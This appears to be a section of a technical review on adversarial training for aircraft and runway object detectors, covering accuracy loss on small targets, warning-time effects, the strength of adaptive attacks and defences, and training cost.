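The perturbation budget limits how faint a target a robust detector can find. If an aircraft is darker than the sky, an attacker can brighten the aircraft by ε and darken the sky by ε, which erases any difference of up to 2ε. With a budget of 8/255, this is 16 brightness levels. The attacker can also turn empty sky into the same blank image. A detector that resisted both attacks would have to give the same answer for a faint aircraft and for empty sky, so it would either miss the aircraft or raise a false alarm on the empty sky.

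Resizing pushes distant aircraft towards that limit. At 2 kilometres, each pixel of the 640-pixel image covers about 13 square metres (3.6 metres on a side), while a light aircraft seen head-on has an outline of roughly 4 square metres. If the aircraft is 60 levels darker than the sky, it can darken a single pixel by at most 60 × 4 / 13, or about 18 levels, and by less in practice because the wings extend into neighbouring pixels. An attack with a budget of 8/255 could hide the aircraft almost entirely. At full resolution, a pixel covers less than one square metre, so the fuselage can darken at least one pixel by most of the 60 levels.

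During adversarial training, the network would train on many such erased aircraft that are still labeled as present. It could respond by ignoring faint spots, which lowers recall, or by reporting them more freely, which raises false alarms. Tsipras and colleagues' model of faint cues suggests the same, since the signal from a distant aircraft consists almost entirely of such cues.

Another possible cause is that a distant aircraft may give a YOLO detector few or no grid cells to learn from. Ghosh and colleagues had this problem without any attacks. Their detector learns from a map that marks the centre of each aircraft, and the mark for a distant aircraft was only one pixel wide, which was too little to learn from, so they enlarged the marks to at least 3 × 3 pixels. Adversarial training doesn't change the number of useful cells, but it makes each one harder to learn from.

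Adversarial training may also lower confidence scores. A distant aircraft often scores only just above the detector's cutoff, so a modest drop in scores could make the detector miss it while still detecting nearby aircraft. AP would not reflect this drop because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the order is unchanged, engineers can lower the cutoff to compensate. AirTrack already runs its detectors at a low cutoff and relies on its last network to reject the extra false alarms, though that network would also need protection against attacks.

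### Accuracy by object size

The best test of these expectations uses COCO photographs. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) used a perturbation budget of 4/255 to adversarially train Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to output a set of objects. They reported AP separately for small, medium and large objects, with large objects covering more than 96 × 96 pixels. During training, they replayed each batch four times, and each gradient computation updated both the weights and the perturbation.

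The table shows clean AP, averaged over the strict IoU thresholds, after ordinary training and after adversarial training. The last column gives the adversarially trained detector's AP under a 20-step PGD attack on the class loss.

| Detector | Object size | Ordinary, clean | Adversarial, clean | Loss in points | Relative loss | Adversarial, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 9.3 | 38% | 5.6 |
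| Faster R-CNN | large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 11.9 | 23% | 22.2 |
| FCOS | small | 26.4 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 38% | 6.4 |
| FCOS | large | 54.4 | 40.8 | 13.6 | 25% | 22.4 |
| DN-DETR | small | 19.4 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 36% | 5.3 |
| DN-DETR | large | 62.0 | 49.6 | 12.4 | 20% | 26.7 |

Large objects lost more points, but small objects lost a larger share of their score. Medium objects fell in between, with relative losses of 25 to 27 percent. The relative loss is more informative for an avoidance system because it better approximates the share of previously detectable aircraft that the system would now miss.

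Small objects also gained the least protection. Under attack, the hardened detectors kept 37 to 42 percent of their clean AP on small objects and about 55 percent on large ones. Their small-object AP of 5 to 6 under attack is better than the near-zero score of the undefended detectors but would be useless for collision avoidance. Li, Chen and Hu suggest that the design elements meant to help with small objects, such as combining features at several scales, stop working properly under attack. Zhang and Wang listed small objects among the remaining failures of their adversarially trained detectors in 2019 and thought better architectures might be necessary.

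The similar relative losses are some evidence against the grid-cell explanation. DN-DETR matches its predictions to objects one to one instead of learning from a grid, yet its relative loss on small objects is almost the same as that of the other two detectors. Limited contrast remains a plausible cause, although no one has measured how the losses vary with object contrast.

Adversarial pre-training recovers less accuracy on small objects than on large ones. The hardened detectors in the table started from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) already adversarially trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Li, Chen and Hu also trained versions from an ordinary backbone, and these lost considerably more clean AP. The robust backbone recovered 28 to 45 percent of that loss on large objects but only 17 to 28 percent on small ones.

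Switching to ConvNeXt-T, a newer backbone of similar size, raised the hardened FCOS's clean AP on small objects from 16.4 to 20.1 and DN-DETR's from 12.5 to 13.4. The paper reports no scores for ConvNeXt detectors after ordinary training, so part of this gain may come from a better network.

These numbers could either overstate or understate the loss for intruders. COCO's small objects include everything up to 32 × 32 pixels, and a light aircraft at 2 kilometres appears far smaller than that, so the loss on real intruders could be greater. But some of the lost AP will come from small boxes that are misplaced by only a pixel or two. Such boxes still accurately give the intruder's direction, which is the main thing an avoidance system needs.

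COCO also has 80 classes, so some of the loss may come from confusion between them, which an aircraft-only detector would avoid. The training method was demanding, and fine-tuning on stored attacks lowered average clean accuracy much less in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, though they did not report results by object size.

Research on overhead images doesn't supply the missing evidence. *ARMOR*, the defence against roof-mounted patches on cars, avoids adversarial training because an earlier defence that used it cut a detector's clean mAP by 36 percent, and because a camera site may have only a few hundred labelled images. The second reason hardly applies to intruders, for which AOT alone has millions of labelled images.

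### Training against noise and fog

Two studies of airborne targets trained detectors on degraded images rather than adversarial ones, so they don't measure the effect of adversarial training. The studies show how much clear-weather accuracy a detector can lose when it learns to handle difficult images.

Arsenos and colleagues fine-tuned their eight detectors on images with simulated weather, noise and blur, then tested them on clean AOT images. AP fell by 0.9 points on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 2.9 for YOLOX to a gain of 1.0 for YOLOv5. On 10,641 images from their own drone flights, all eight detectors improved, and YOLOv5's AP rose from 37.3 to 48.6. In this study, training on harder images lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly, probably because the simulated corruptions resembled real ones.

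Training against fog caused a larger loss of accuracy. Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, used videos of drones filmed from the ground. They trained one YOLOv5m, a medium-sized YOLOv5, on clear images and another on an equal mixture of clear and artificially foggy ones. On clear test images, the score averaged over strict IoU thresholds was 56.7 for the first model and 51.5 for the second, a relative loss of 9 percent. They trained each version three times, and the scores varied by well under one point, so the difference did not come from one unusual run. At the looser threshold of 0.50, the score fell only from 95.6 to 93.8. Recall fell from 91.9 to 89.6 percent, so the model trained with fog missed about 28 percent more drones.

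| Drone size in the 1,920-pixel image | Clear training | Clear and foggy training | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (under 50 pixels) | 52.8 | 44.8 | 15% |
| Medium (50 to 90 pixels) | 52.5 | 48.8 | 7% |
| Large (90 pixels or more) | 59.6 | 55.0 | 8% |

The scores are again averages over strict thresholds on clear images. Small drones lost about twice as large a share of their score as the others, much as small objects did on COCO. Levy Birkental and colleagues call their findings on small targets provisional. Only 27 of the 280,067 labelled drones are less than 10 pixels across. A 50-pixel drone is about 17 pixels wide after the image is resized to 640 pixels, which is several times the width of the light aircraft at 2 kilometres.

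In the same study, running the clear-trained detector on larger images, at 1,280 pixels instead of 640, lowered recall on small drones in clear weather from 94.7 to 91.7 percent because the detector had learned what drones look like at the lower resolution. To benefit from the extra pixels, engineers would also have to retrain it at the higher resolution and accept slower inference.

### From lost range to lost seconds

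For an intruder, detection range matters because it determines warning time:

t = R / v

where v is the closing speed. At 100 metres per second, an aircraft first detected at 2,000 metres is 20 seconds away. If adversarial training reduced the detection range to 1,600 metres, the warning time would fall to 16 seconds, a loss of 4 seconds or 20 percent. The 1,600 metres is an assumption, since no one has measured this reduction. From the formula for w, it corresponds to a detector that needs the target to be about 15 pixels wide instead of 12.

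An aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute needs about four seconds to gain 100 feet, the vertical distance that separates a near mid-air collision from a safer pass. A crew or autopilot with 16 seconds left could still make that climb, but the same percentage loss would be more serious for a system with less range. A 20 percent loss from AirTrack's 700 metres would reduce the warning from 7 seconds to 5.6, and confirming the track and starting the manoeuvre take up some of that time.

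Closing speeds vary widely. In *Demonstrating ViSafe*, Kapoor, Higgins and colleagues (2025) flew a camera-only avoidance system, built on AirTrack, against intruders closing at up to 144 kilometres per hour, or 40 metres per second. At that speed, the aircraft close a 700-metre gap in 17.5 seconds. In the encounters that Smyers and colleagues simulated, both aircraft fly at 60 to 70 metres per second, so a head-on pair closes at 120 to 140 metres per second and covers 700 metres in only 5 or 6 seconds. A landing aircraft at 70 metres per second needs about 86 seconds to cover the last 6,000 metres, and would still have 69 seconds if its detection range for the runway fell by 20 percent.

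A drop in recall on single images translates into lost time in a less direct way, because a tracker gets many chances to see the same aircraft. Suppose that it needs three detections in a row, that each frame is an independent chance, and that the camera system processes 8 frames per second, as the one in Kapoor and colleagues' tests does. If p is the recall on each frame, the average number of frames before the track starts is

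(1 − p³) / ((1 − p) p³)

At 82 percent recall, roughly what the undefended YOLOv8s achieved beyond 500 metres, this takes 4.5 frames, or about 0.6 seconds. A relative loss of 15 percent, the fog study's figure for small drones, would lower recall to 70 percent and raise the time to 0.8 seconds. A 37 percent loss, similar to that on small COCO objects, would lower recall to 52 percent and raise the time to 1.6 seconds. Even with this larger loss, an intruder closing at 100 metres per second would get only about 100 metres closer during the added delay.

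However, real misses are not independent. An aircraft that is too faint against a hazy hillside in one frame will probably be too faint in the next, so the detector may miss it for many seconds until it appears large enough. Losses of several hundred metres in detection range would come from those cases, and average recall on separate images can't reveal them.

AOT's sequences would allow a direct measurement, since many of them include the range to the intruder. Researchers could train the same detector with and without adversarial examples, run both versions on unaltered sequences, and compare the distances at which the probability of holding a track falls below 95 percent. Dividing the difference by the closing speed would give how much warning time the defence removes on an ordinary flight.

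## Tests with stronger and adaptive attacks

Adversarial training justifies the loss of warning time on ordinary flights only if the detector also withstands attacks stronger than those used in training. Many published defences fail against such attacks. In one comparison, a texture attack built against the defended detectors reduced most of them to an average precision (AP) below 7, close to the undefended detector's 0.2, while a detector trained on patches combined with faint noise kept an AP of 60.2. Neither of the two aviation studies of adversarial training tested its detector this thoroughly.

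### How a test can go beyond the training

A test attack is stronger than the training attack if it gives the attacker more steps, more room to change pixels, a choice of what to damage, or more information about the detector. If the detector scores higher under a stronger attack than under a weaker one, the stronger attack failed to find changes it was allowed to make.

Adding steps is the simplest way to strengthen an attack. Tang and Li's scores on the LEVIR satellite images fell further when the attack went from five PGD steps to ten. A tester should keep adding steps until the score levels off, and restart the attack from several random points because a single run can get stuck.

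A larger budget shows whether protection fades gradually or collapses just beyond the training limit. It also tests the attack itself. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey rectangle, in which no detector can find a runway. If a detector still scores well at that budget, the attack isn't working, and its results at smaller budgets are poor evidence of robustness.

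A defence against attacks that shift boxes may not stop attacks that make objects disappear, so a tester has to attack each loss separately and in combination. On YOLOv4, attacking the objectness loss did about five times as much damage as attacking either of the other losses.

An attacker may also change the image in a different way. Faint noise covers the whole image, so the attacker would probably have to tamper with the data between the camera and the computer. A printed patch only requires access to the object. An adversarial texture covers most of an object's surface, for example as a pattern on clothing.

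Finally, attackers differ in what they know. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the images or patches against a similar, undefended model and hopes they also work on the real target. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and has the defended detector's weights. Few attackers would have that much information, but a fleet's detector is hard to keep secret if its weights are stored on every aircraft.

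### Why one-step training can fail

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with FGSM and a budget of 8/255. It labelled 85.18 percent of the clean images correctly, but none of them when they were attacked by PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts.

FGSM moves almost every colour value by the full budget, so the training penalises mistakes only at these extreme points. The network can learn to resist these full-size changes and remain vulnerable to smaller ones.

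A made-up loss in one dimension shows how this can happen. Let δ be the size of the change, from 0 to 8, and suppose that the loss is

L(δ) = δ (8 − δ) / 16

The loss rises from δ = 0, so FGSM takes one full step to δ = 8. The loss there is 0 again, so a one-step test would find no weakness in this network. PGD with a step size of 2 moves to δ = 2 and then to δ = 4, where the loss reaches its maximum of 1.

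Researchers call this sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) defines it as overfitting to the weak training attack, as distinct from memorising the training images. In that study, accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped sharply around the 13th pass through the data, while accuracy under FGSM jumped.

Wong and colleagues found that starting the single step from a random point within the budget can prevent the collapse, depending on the step size. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results in percent.

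| Training attack (budget 8/255) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8, from the clean image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| One step of 8, from a random point | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| One step of 10, from a random point | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| One step of 16, from a random point | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

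If the starting point is uniform between −8 and 8 and the step size is s, the share of colour values that end up strictly inside the budget is 1 − s/16. This share is a half for a step of 8 and three eighths for a step of 10. For a step of 16 it is zero, so the training again covers only the extreme points and the protection disappears.

The network with the highest clean accuracy in the table has no protection, but an engineer who looked only at clean accuracy and one-step attacks could easily choose it.

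A random start doesn't always prevent the collapse. In *Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021), plain FGSM training collapsed after about 30 passes through the data, and FAST-FGSM, which adds a random start, collapsed after about 180. According to *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024), even a later method that adds noise to the single step fails at larger perturbation budgets.

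Engineers can run many-step PGD on held-out images after each training epoch and keep the last weights from before any sudden drop in the score. A wide gap between one-step and many-step scores is a warning sign, as is a sudden improvement under FGSM. PGD can also miss effective attacks when gradients are misleading, so testers should include an attack that doesn't use gradients. The standard test suite for classifiers is AutoAttack, which combines multi-step PGD with a random search. No equally established suite exists for detectors, which have several losses and thousands of outputs.

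### Training on patches and faint noise

The most thorough adaptive tests of an adversarially trained detector come from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, which they presented at the ICCV conference. Their method combines two kinds of change in each training image:

x′ = Apply(δ_p ⊙ M, x) + δ_g

Here δ_g is faint noise over the whole image, limited to 4/255. The patch δ_p may change pixels by up to 64/255, and the mask M selects which parts of the patch to use. The program places a patch at a random position inside an object's box, but skips about half of the objects so that the detector also learns from unpatched ones. On a square box, the patch is 40 percent as wide as the box. The program divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the half with the largest gradients, where changes would affect the loss most.

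The team trained a Faster R-CNN on COCO and tested how well it detected people. The patch attack, AdvPatch, puts a pattern on each person in the Inria photographs. The two texture attacks, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, cover the clothing of a computer-generated person placed in various scenes. The team added all the attacks digitally and built them with full knowledge of each defended detector. Results are AP in percent at an IoU threshold of 0.50.

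| Faster R-CNN | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean generated scenes | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Trained to detect patches (AD-YOLO) | 90.0 | 39.0 | 90.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Faint noise, Zhang and Wang's method | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Faint noise, Li, Chen and Hu's method | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

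PBCAT lowers clean AP by 0.8 points on the photographs. On the generated scenes, its clean AP is 6.1 points higher than the undefended detector's. Li, Chen and Hu's detector scores the same 92.5 there, so the gain probably comes from the training recipe the two methods share, which starts from an adversarially trained backbone. These clean tests are also fairly easy, with only one class and a loose IoU threshold, and the generated set has just 130 test images. The paper reports no clean score on COCO's 80 classes, where Li, Chen and Hu's method, with the same noise budget, lowered clean AP by 20 to 38 percent, depending on object size.

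Training only on square patches gave no useful protection. The detector scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly below the undefended detector, and less than 2 under either texture attack. Adding the faint noise raised its scores to 72.8 under AdvPatch, 24.9 under AdvTexture and 19.5 under AdvCaT. Selecting the most vulnerable parts of the patch accounts for the rest of the improvement. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the training patch's width cut the score under AdvPatch from 78.3 to 63.4 and under AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6. The team suspects that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from.

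Results vary considerably between architectures. PBCAT raised the score of the one-stage detector FCOS under AdvTexture from 0.0 to 55.1, but that of DN-DETR only from 0.3 to 16.8. Training FCOS on faint noise alone lowered its score under AdvPatch from 53.9 to 29.9. A defence that works on one detector therefore needs new tests before engineers use it on another.

The same PBCAT detector scores higher under transfer attacks. Its AP was 90.9 and 86.3 under two kinds of patch built against the undefended Faster R-CNN, compared with 77.6 under the AdvPatch attack built against the defended weights. Part of the gap may come from differences between the attacks, but testing only with transferred patches would have made the detector seem almost fully robust to patch attacks.

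Li, Zhu and colleagues left out YOLO detectors. They argue that a detector can be adversarially trained successfully only if its backbone has already been adversarially trained, usually on ImageNet. YOLO models use custom backbones, for which no such pre-trained versions were available, and training one was beyond the scope of the project. They expect PBCAT to work on YOLO if someone supplies the backbone or the computing power. However, Choi and Tian made YOLOv4 more robust with online adversarial training. The strongest adaptive results therefore come from detectors that differ from those in most recent runway systems.

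### Aerial images and defence-aware patches

*ARMOR*, the defence against roof-mounted patches on cars, is closer to aviation. Its main detector is a YOLOv3, and the attacker designs one pattern for all cars. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker knows the training method and has the final weights.

The team had only 780 images for training and 63 for testing. Instead of ordinary adversarial training, they use two techniques that need less computation. They place patches of random pixels on the cars and, for part of the training, black out everything outside the cars' boxes. Later they mix the original images back in, because a detector trained only on blacked-out images learns to treat any visible background as a car.

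The team tried ordinary adversarial training by fine-tuning and reported that it was highly unstable and did badly in every setting, but the paper gives no scores for it. The nearest baseline is fine-tuning with simulated weather. The table gives AP and the average confidence assigned to real cars, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Clean AP | AP, defence-aware patch | Clean confidence | Confidence, defence-aware patch |
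|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with weather | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.14 |
| Plus random patches | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Plus blacked-out backgrounds | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| ARMOR (all steps) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.62 |

Under attack, ARMOR's AP is only slightly higher than that of fine-tuning (0.97 against 0.95), but its confidence scores are much higher. The attack lowers the fine-tuned detector's scores for nearly all cars, but the cars still rank above most of the background, so AP barely changes. At the usual cutoff of 0.50, the fine-tuned detector would miss most of these cars. It would find most of them at a much lower cutoff, though this might not hold for harder scenes. An aviation test should therefore report recall at the cutoff the aircraft would use.

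The team also varied the defence-aware attack by changing one setting at a time. ARMOR's average confidence ranged from 0.66 down to 0.48, just under the usual cutoff. The most damaging change was starting from a random pattern instead of a patch made for the undefended detector. The paper reports no attack that combines the changes that made it stronger, so confidence in the worst case could be lower. ARMOR still did better than its competitors, whose confidence was between 0.14 and 0.30 under the original attack. Some of the competitors' scores are probably too high, because three defences that process the image or average over noisy copies were tested against the patch made for the plain fine-tuned detector, not one designed to get past their extra steps.

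A smaller model, YOLO11n, was tested only against a transferred patch, and ARMOR raised its average confidence from 0.55 to 0.68. ARMOR did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on clean images of fast-moving toy cars, where motion blur reduced its average confidence to 0.65, compared with 0.95 for ordinary fine-tuning. This may be a problem for cameras on aircraft, where vibration and motion can blur images on any flight.

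### Detecting the patch itself

Another approach teaches the detector to recognise patches as an extra class of object. Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani (2025) did this with YOLOv5x in *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation*. Their detector, Ad_YOLO+, extends the earlier AD-YOLO. They made patches by attacking ordinary YOLOv5 models using drone photographs, pasted the patches onto objects, and trained the detector on batches of 80 percent clean and 20 percent patched images.

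The tests ran in AirSim, a simulator for drones and cars, where the detector helped a vehicle follow a target. In every frame, the program placed a patch over 30 percent of the target's box. Over 30 runs, which included flying towards a stationary target and driving behind a moving one, the highest robust accuracy was 80.18 percent, with a stationary target. Accuracy was only 1.71 points lower when the target moved, but it dropped considerably when the patch covered half of the box. The detector also failed to recognise patches made from other image collections, including COCO and ImageNet.

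Gu and colleagues call these attacks adaptive because the patch's position and size follow the target. The attacker did not rebuild the patch against Ad_YOLO+, so these would usually be called transfer attacks. They also describe their robust accuracy as provable, but the paper contains no calculation that guarantees a result for every possible patch.

The reported accuracies also need caution. A table labelled as the COCO test set gives Ad_YOLO+ a mAP of 74.63, compared with 72.02 for the undefended YOLOv5x, but the paper elsewhere gives the same 74.63 as the robust accuracy on patched images. Three other numbers in the table of Ad_YOLO+ results (59.13, 78.91 and 85.4) also appear as the strength of attacks on undefended detectors. A reader can't tell from these figures how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

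Independent tests of the earlier AD-YOLO, which detects patches, suggest that most of its protection depends on the attacker ignoring the defence. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested 11 defences with patches built against 11 undefended detectors. AD-YOLO raised the average AP on people from 30.7 to 63.1. In the PBCAT comparison, where the attacker built the patches against the defended model, it raised AP only from 37.3 to 39.0 and lowered clean AP by 6.2 points. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the PBCAT team had to rebuild AD-YOLO on Faster R-CNN.

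Zheng and colleagues also found that the defence that located patches best did not restore the most detections. Ad_YOLO+'s AP of 85.35 for finding patches is therefore weak evidence that it still detects the objects underneath.

In their tests with printed patches, the attacks weakened as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Distance should limit patches even more in aviation. In an image 2,448 pixels wide from a camera with a 60-degree field of view, a one-metre-wide patch spans about 42 pixels on a vehicle 50 metres away, but only about one pixel on an aircraft 2 kilometres away. Printed patches therefore look like a realistic threat to detectors used on the airport surface, and a much smaller one to the early detection of intruder aircraft.

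### Test strength in the two aviation studies

The table applies these checks to the federated runway study and to Tang and Li's airport-surface study.

| Check | Runway: Li and colleagues | Airport surface: Tang and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | Seven algorithms, including FGSM and PGD | One FGSM step against box position |
| Attack used in testing | The same seven algorithms | Five PGD steps against box position, and ten in an extra test on LEVIR |
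| Rebuilt against the defended model? | Not stated | Probably, but not stated |
| Perturbation budget | Not stated | Not stated |
| Attacks on other losses | Not stated | None reported |
| Patches or textures | None reported | None reported |

The attack in the runway test isn't clearly stronger than the training attack in any respect, and the paper doesn't give the number of attack steps. If the group made the test images by attacking a different model, they never tested the defended network against an attack on its own weights.

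Averaging over seven attacks can also hide a serious weakness. The network's error is 19.5 percent on clean synthetic images and 21.4 percent on attacked ones. If six of the attacks had no effect, the seventh could have caused an error of

7 × 21.4 − 6 × 19.5 = 32.8 percent

and the average would be the same. A real attacker would use only the attack that works best. Reporting the seven errors separately would have settled this at no extra computing cost.

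The airport test is stronger than the training attack because it uses more steps. Tang and Li probably attacked each detector separately. An attack built on one detector usually does less harm to another, but the larger undefended YOLOv5m fell from 82.7 to 31.4 mAP on the airport images, almost exactly the score of the small YOLOv5s. The single training step apparently started from the clean image, as it did when Wong and colleagues' classifier collapsed. On LEVIR the detector still scored 68.3 under a ten-step attack, so it did not collapse completely there, perhaps because the attacked images had a low weight in training. Tang and Li report no ten-step test on the airport images.

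Neither study therefore establishes how much protection adversarial training would give against a determined attacker. A better test would take the attacks that Lébé and colleagues used on their constrained runway detectors and run them against an adversarially trained runway detector, increasing the number of steps until the scores stop falling. This would give the first robust accuracy for such a detector that engineers could compare with its clean accuracy.

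## Measurements of training cost

Training against more attack steps and more kinds of attack takes more computation. On a data set the size of LARD, adversarial training would take very roughly 30 to 370 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor) at the image sizes common in detector research, and several times as much at full resolution. These estimates are based on measurements of general-purpose detectors because the runway study does not report training time.

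### Counting passes

Training cost is easiest to count in forward-backward passes. In the forward half, the network turns an image into an output and a loss. In the backward half, the program works back from the loss through the layers to calculate gradients. Ordinary training needs one pass per image in each epoch (one trip through the training data). FGSM training needs two, as Wong and colleagues point out, one for the gradient of the pixels and one for the gradient of the weights on the altered image. PGD with K steps needs K + 1. Over E epochs with N images, the total is

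passes = N · E · (K + 1)

Fifty epochs on LARD's 14,433 training images would take 0.7 million passes for ordinary training, 1.4 million for FGSM and 7.9 million for ten-step PGD.

Measured times are slightly lower than this count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2019) reports training a CIFAR-10 classifier in 780 minutes without attacks and in 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, 6.9 times as long instead of 8. One likely reason is that an attack step needs only part of a pass. In a full pass, a typical layer does three multiplications of similar size: one in the forward half, one to compute the gradient for the layer before it, and one to compute the gradient of its own weights. An attack doesn't need the last one. If the software skips it, an attack step takes about two thirds as long as a full pass, and seven-step PGD takes 7 × 2/3 + 1, or about 5.7, times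 as long as ordinary training.

Many detector methods need extra passes. Tang and Li add the losses on the clean and the attacked image, so a straightforward version of their airport training takes three passes per image. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) saves one of them by also training on the clean image during the pass that builds the attack. Methods that choose the most harmful of several attacks also need extra passes. With m one-step attacks, the program runs the clean image forward once and backward m times, runs the m altered images forward to compare their losses, and runs the one with the highest loss backward. This takes m + 1 passes: three for Zhang and Wang's two attacks and four for Choi and Tian's three.

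Patch attacks can further multiply the number of passes if the program handles each object separately. Li, Zhu and colleagues, who developed PBCAT, estimate that one earlier classifier method would need n · (t + k) passes per update on a detector, where n is the number of objects, t the number of steps spent choosing a position and k the number of attack steps. With t = 4 and k = 10, an image of one runway would need 14 passes and an apron scene with five aircraft 70. This estimate is pessimistic because a single backward pass gives the gradients for every patch in the image, and only the search for positions has to treat objects one by one.

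Testing can take as much computation as training. Wong and colleagues tested their classifiers with an attack of 50 steps and 10 restarts, or 500 steps per image. Running this test on LARD's 2,221 synthetic test images would take about as much computation as 50 epochs of ordinary training.

### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi and colleagues' method avoids the extra passes by taking the image gradient and the weight gradient from the same backward pass. To find the weight gradients of the first layer, the program has to work back through the whole network anyway, and the pixels are only one small step further. For each batch of images, the method works as follows:

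1. Add the current perturbation δ to the images. It is zero at the start of training and afterwards carries over from the previous batch.
2. Run the network on the altered images and compute the loss with the correct labels.
3. Run one backward pass, which gives both the gradient of the weights and the gradient of the pixels.
4. Update the weights with the first gradient, and update the perturbation with the sign of the second:

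   δ ← clip( δ + ε · sign(∇ₓ L), −ε, ε )

5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch, m times in all, then move to the next batch.

Each repeat ("replay") both updates the network and advances the attack by one step. Dividing the number of epochs by the number of replays, m, keeps the total computation unchanged. With eight replays, CIFAR-10 training took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training, and the network was about 46 percent accurate under attack, similar to one trained with seven-step PGD.

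The trade-off is that the network sees each image on fewer separate occasions. Each attack step also uses a gradient computed just before the latest weight update, so the attack is always slightly out of date.

Carrying the perturbation δ over to new images seems odd, because it was built for different ones. *SORA* (2026) links the choice to universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network on many images. Wong and colleagues doubt that an old perturbation is a good starting point for a new batch and think the method works mainly because it starts from something other than zero. In their one-step training results, random starting points worked slightly better than carried-over ones, which supports their view.

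Batch normalisation can make gradient reuse harder. In *Fast AdvProp*, a study of image classifiers, training became unstable when the attack used long-run averages for normalisation and the training used statistics from the current batch. Using batch statistics for both let information leak between images in the batch, and training accuracy became suspiciously high. Shuffling the images into different subsets prevented this. YOLO detectors also rely on batch normalisation, so a team training a runway detector might have the same problems.

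"Free" adversarial training is also free only in comparison with ordinary training of the same length. Wong and colleagues used lower-precision arithmetic and learning-rate schedules that need fewer epochs, and trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in about 12 minutes with randomly started FGSM, 21 minutes with free training and 69 minutes with seven-step PGD. The original PGD training took 4,966 minutes. The two PGD runs used different networks, but the 72-fold difference shows that the training recipe can affect training time more than the number of attack steps does.

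### Training times for detectors

Li, Zhu and colleagues measured how long PBCAT took to train on COCO's 118,287 training images with eight RTX 3090 GPUs. They compared this with the time taken by Li, Chen and Hu's free training on faint noise.

| Detector | Faint noise only | PBCAT | Increase | PBCAT, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 34 h | 44 h | 29% | 352 |
| FCOS | 26 h | 38 h | 46% | 304 |
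| DN-DETR | 32 h | 48 h | 50% | 384 |

PBCAT needs only one pass per update. Li, Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to choosing the patch positions, which their program does on the CPU. A GPU version would probably be faster. Training lasted the equivalent of 48 epochs, but with eight replays, the detector went through the COCO images only six times.

The PBCAT paper describes the method's training computation as comparable to that of standard training, but its table gives no time for standard training, so the comparison rests on the number of passes through the network. The reported hours also exclude the adversarial pre-training of the backbone on ImageNet. A team with a YOLO runway detector would have to add that step or do without it. Adding it may be practical, since Wong and colleagues trained a robust ImageNet classifier in 12 hours, though with a perturbation limit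 of 2/255, half of PBCAT's limit for faint noise.

### Attacks built in advance

Training on pre-generated attacks shifts most of the computation to before training begins. Winter and colleagues timed three attacks on one TITAN RTX, with logging and saving turned off. EBAD took 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At these rates, generating attacks for the roughly 5,000 VOC2007 training photographs takes about 24, 61 and 117 GPU-hours, respectively.

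LARD has nearly three times as many training images. At the benchmark's image size, the attacks would take

- EBAD: 14,433 × 17 s ≈ 68 GPU-hours
- OSFD: 14,433 × 44 s ≈ 176 GPU-hours
- CAA: 14,433 × 84 s ≈ 337 GPU-hours

The mixture that protected YOLOv3 best overall, three quarters OSFD and one quarter EBAD, would take about 149. PhantomSponges has no time per image because it adds the same pattern to every photograph.

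Faint-noise training of Faster R-CNN took 272 GPU-hours on COCO, so the same schedule would take about 33 GPU-hours on LARD's smaller training set. This allows a rough comparison with online methods. The other training times below are calculated from the pass counts.

| Procedure on LARD | Building attacks | Training | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or free adversarial training | 0 | 33 | 33 |
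| Online, FGSM | 0 | 66 | 66 |
| Online, seven-step PGD | 0 | 266 | 266 |
| Stored EBAD images | 68 | 33 | 101 |
| Stored OSFD images | 176 | 33 | 210 |
| Stored CAA images | 337 | 33 | 370 |

The table combines two kinds of graphics processor and different detectors, so the totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It still shows that stored attacks don't always save compute. They do when the attack is simple. Ten-step PGD images built once and reused for 50 epochs take 60 passes per image, compared with 550 if they are rebuilt every epoch. The attacks in the benchmark are so elaborate that building them cancels this saving, and free training takes much less compute than any of them.

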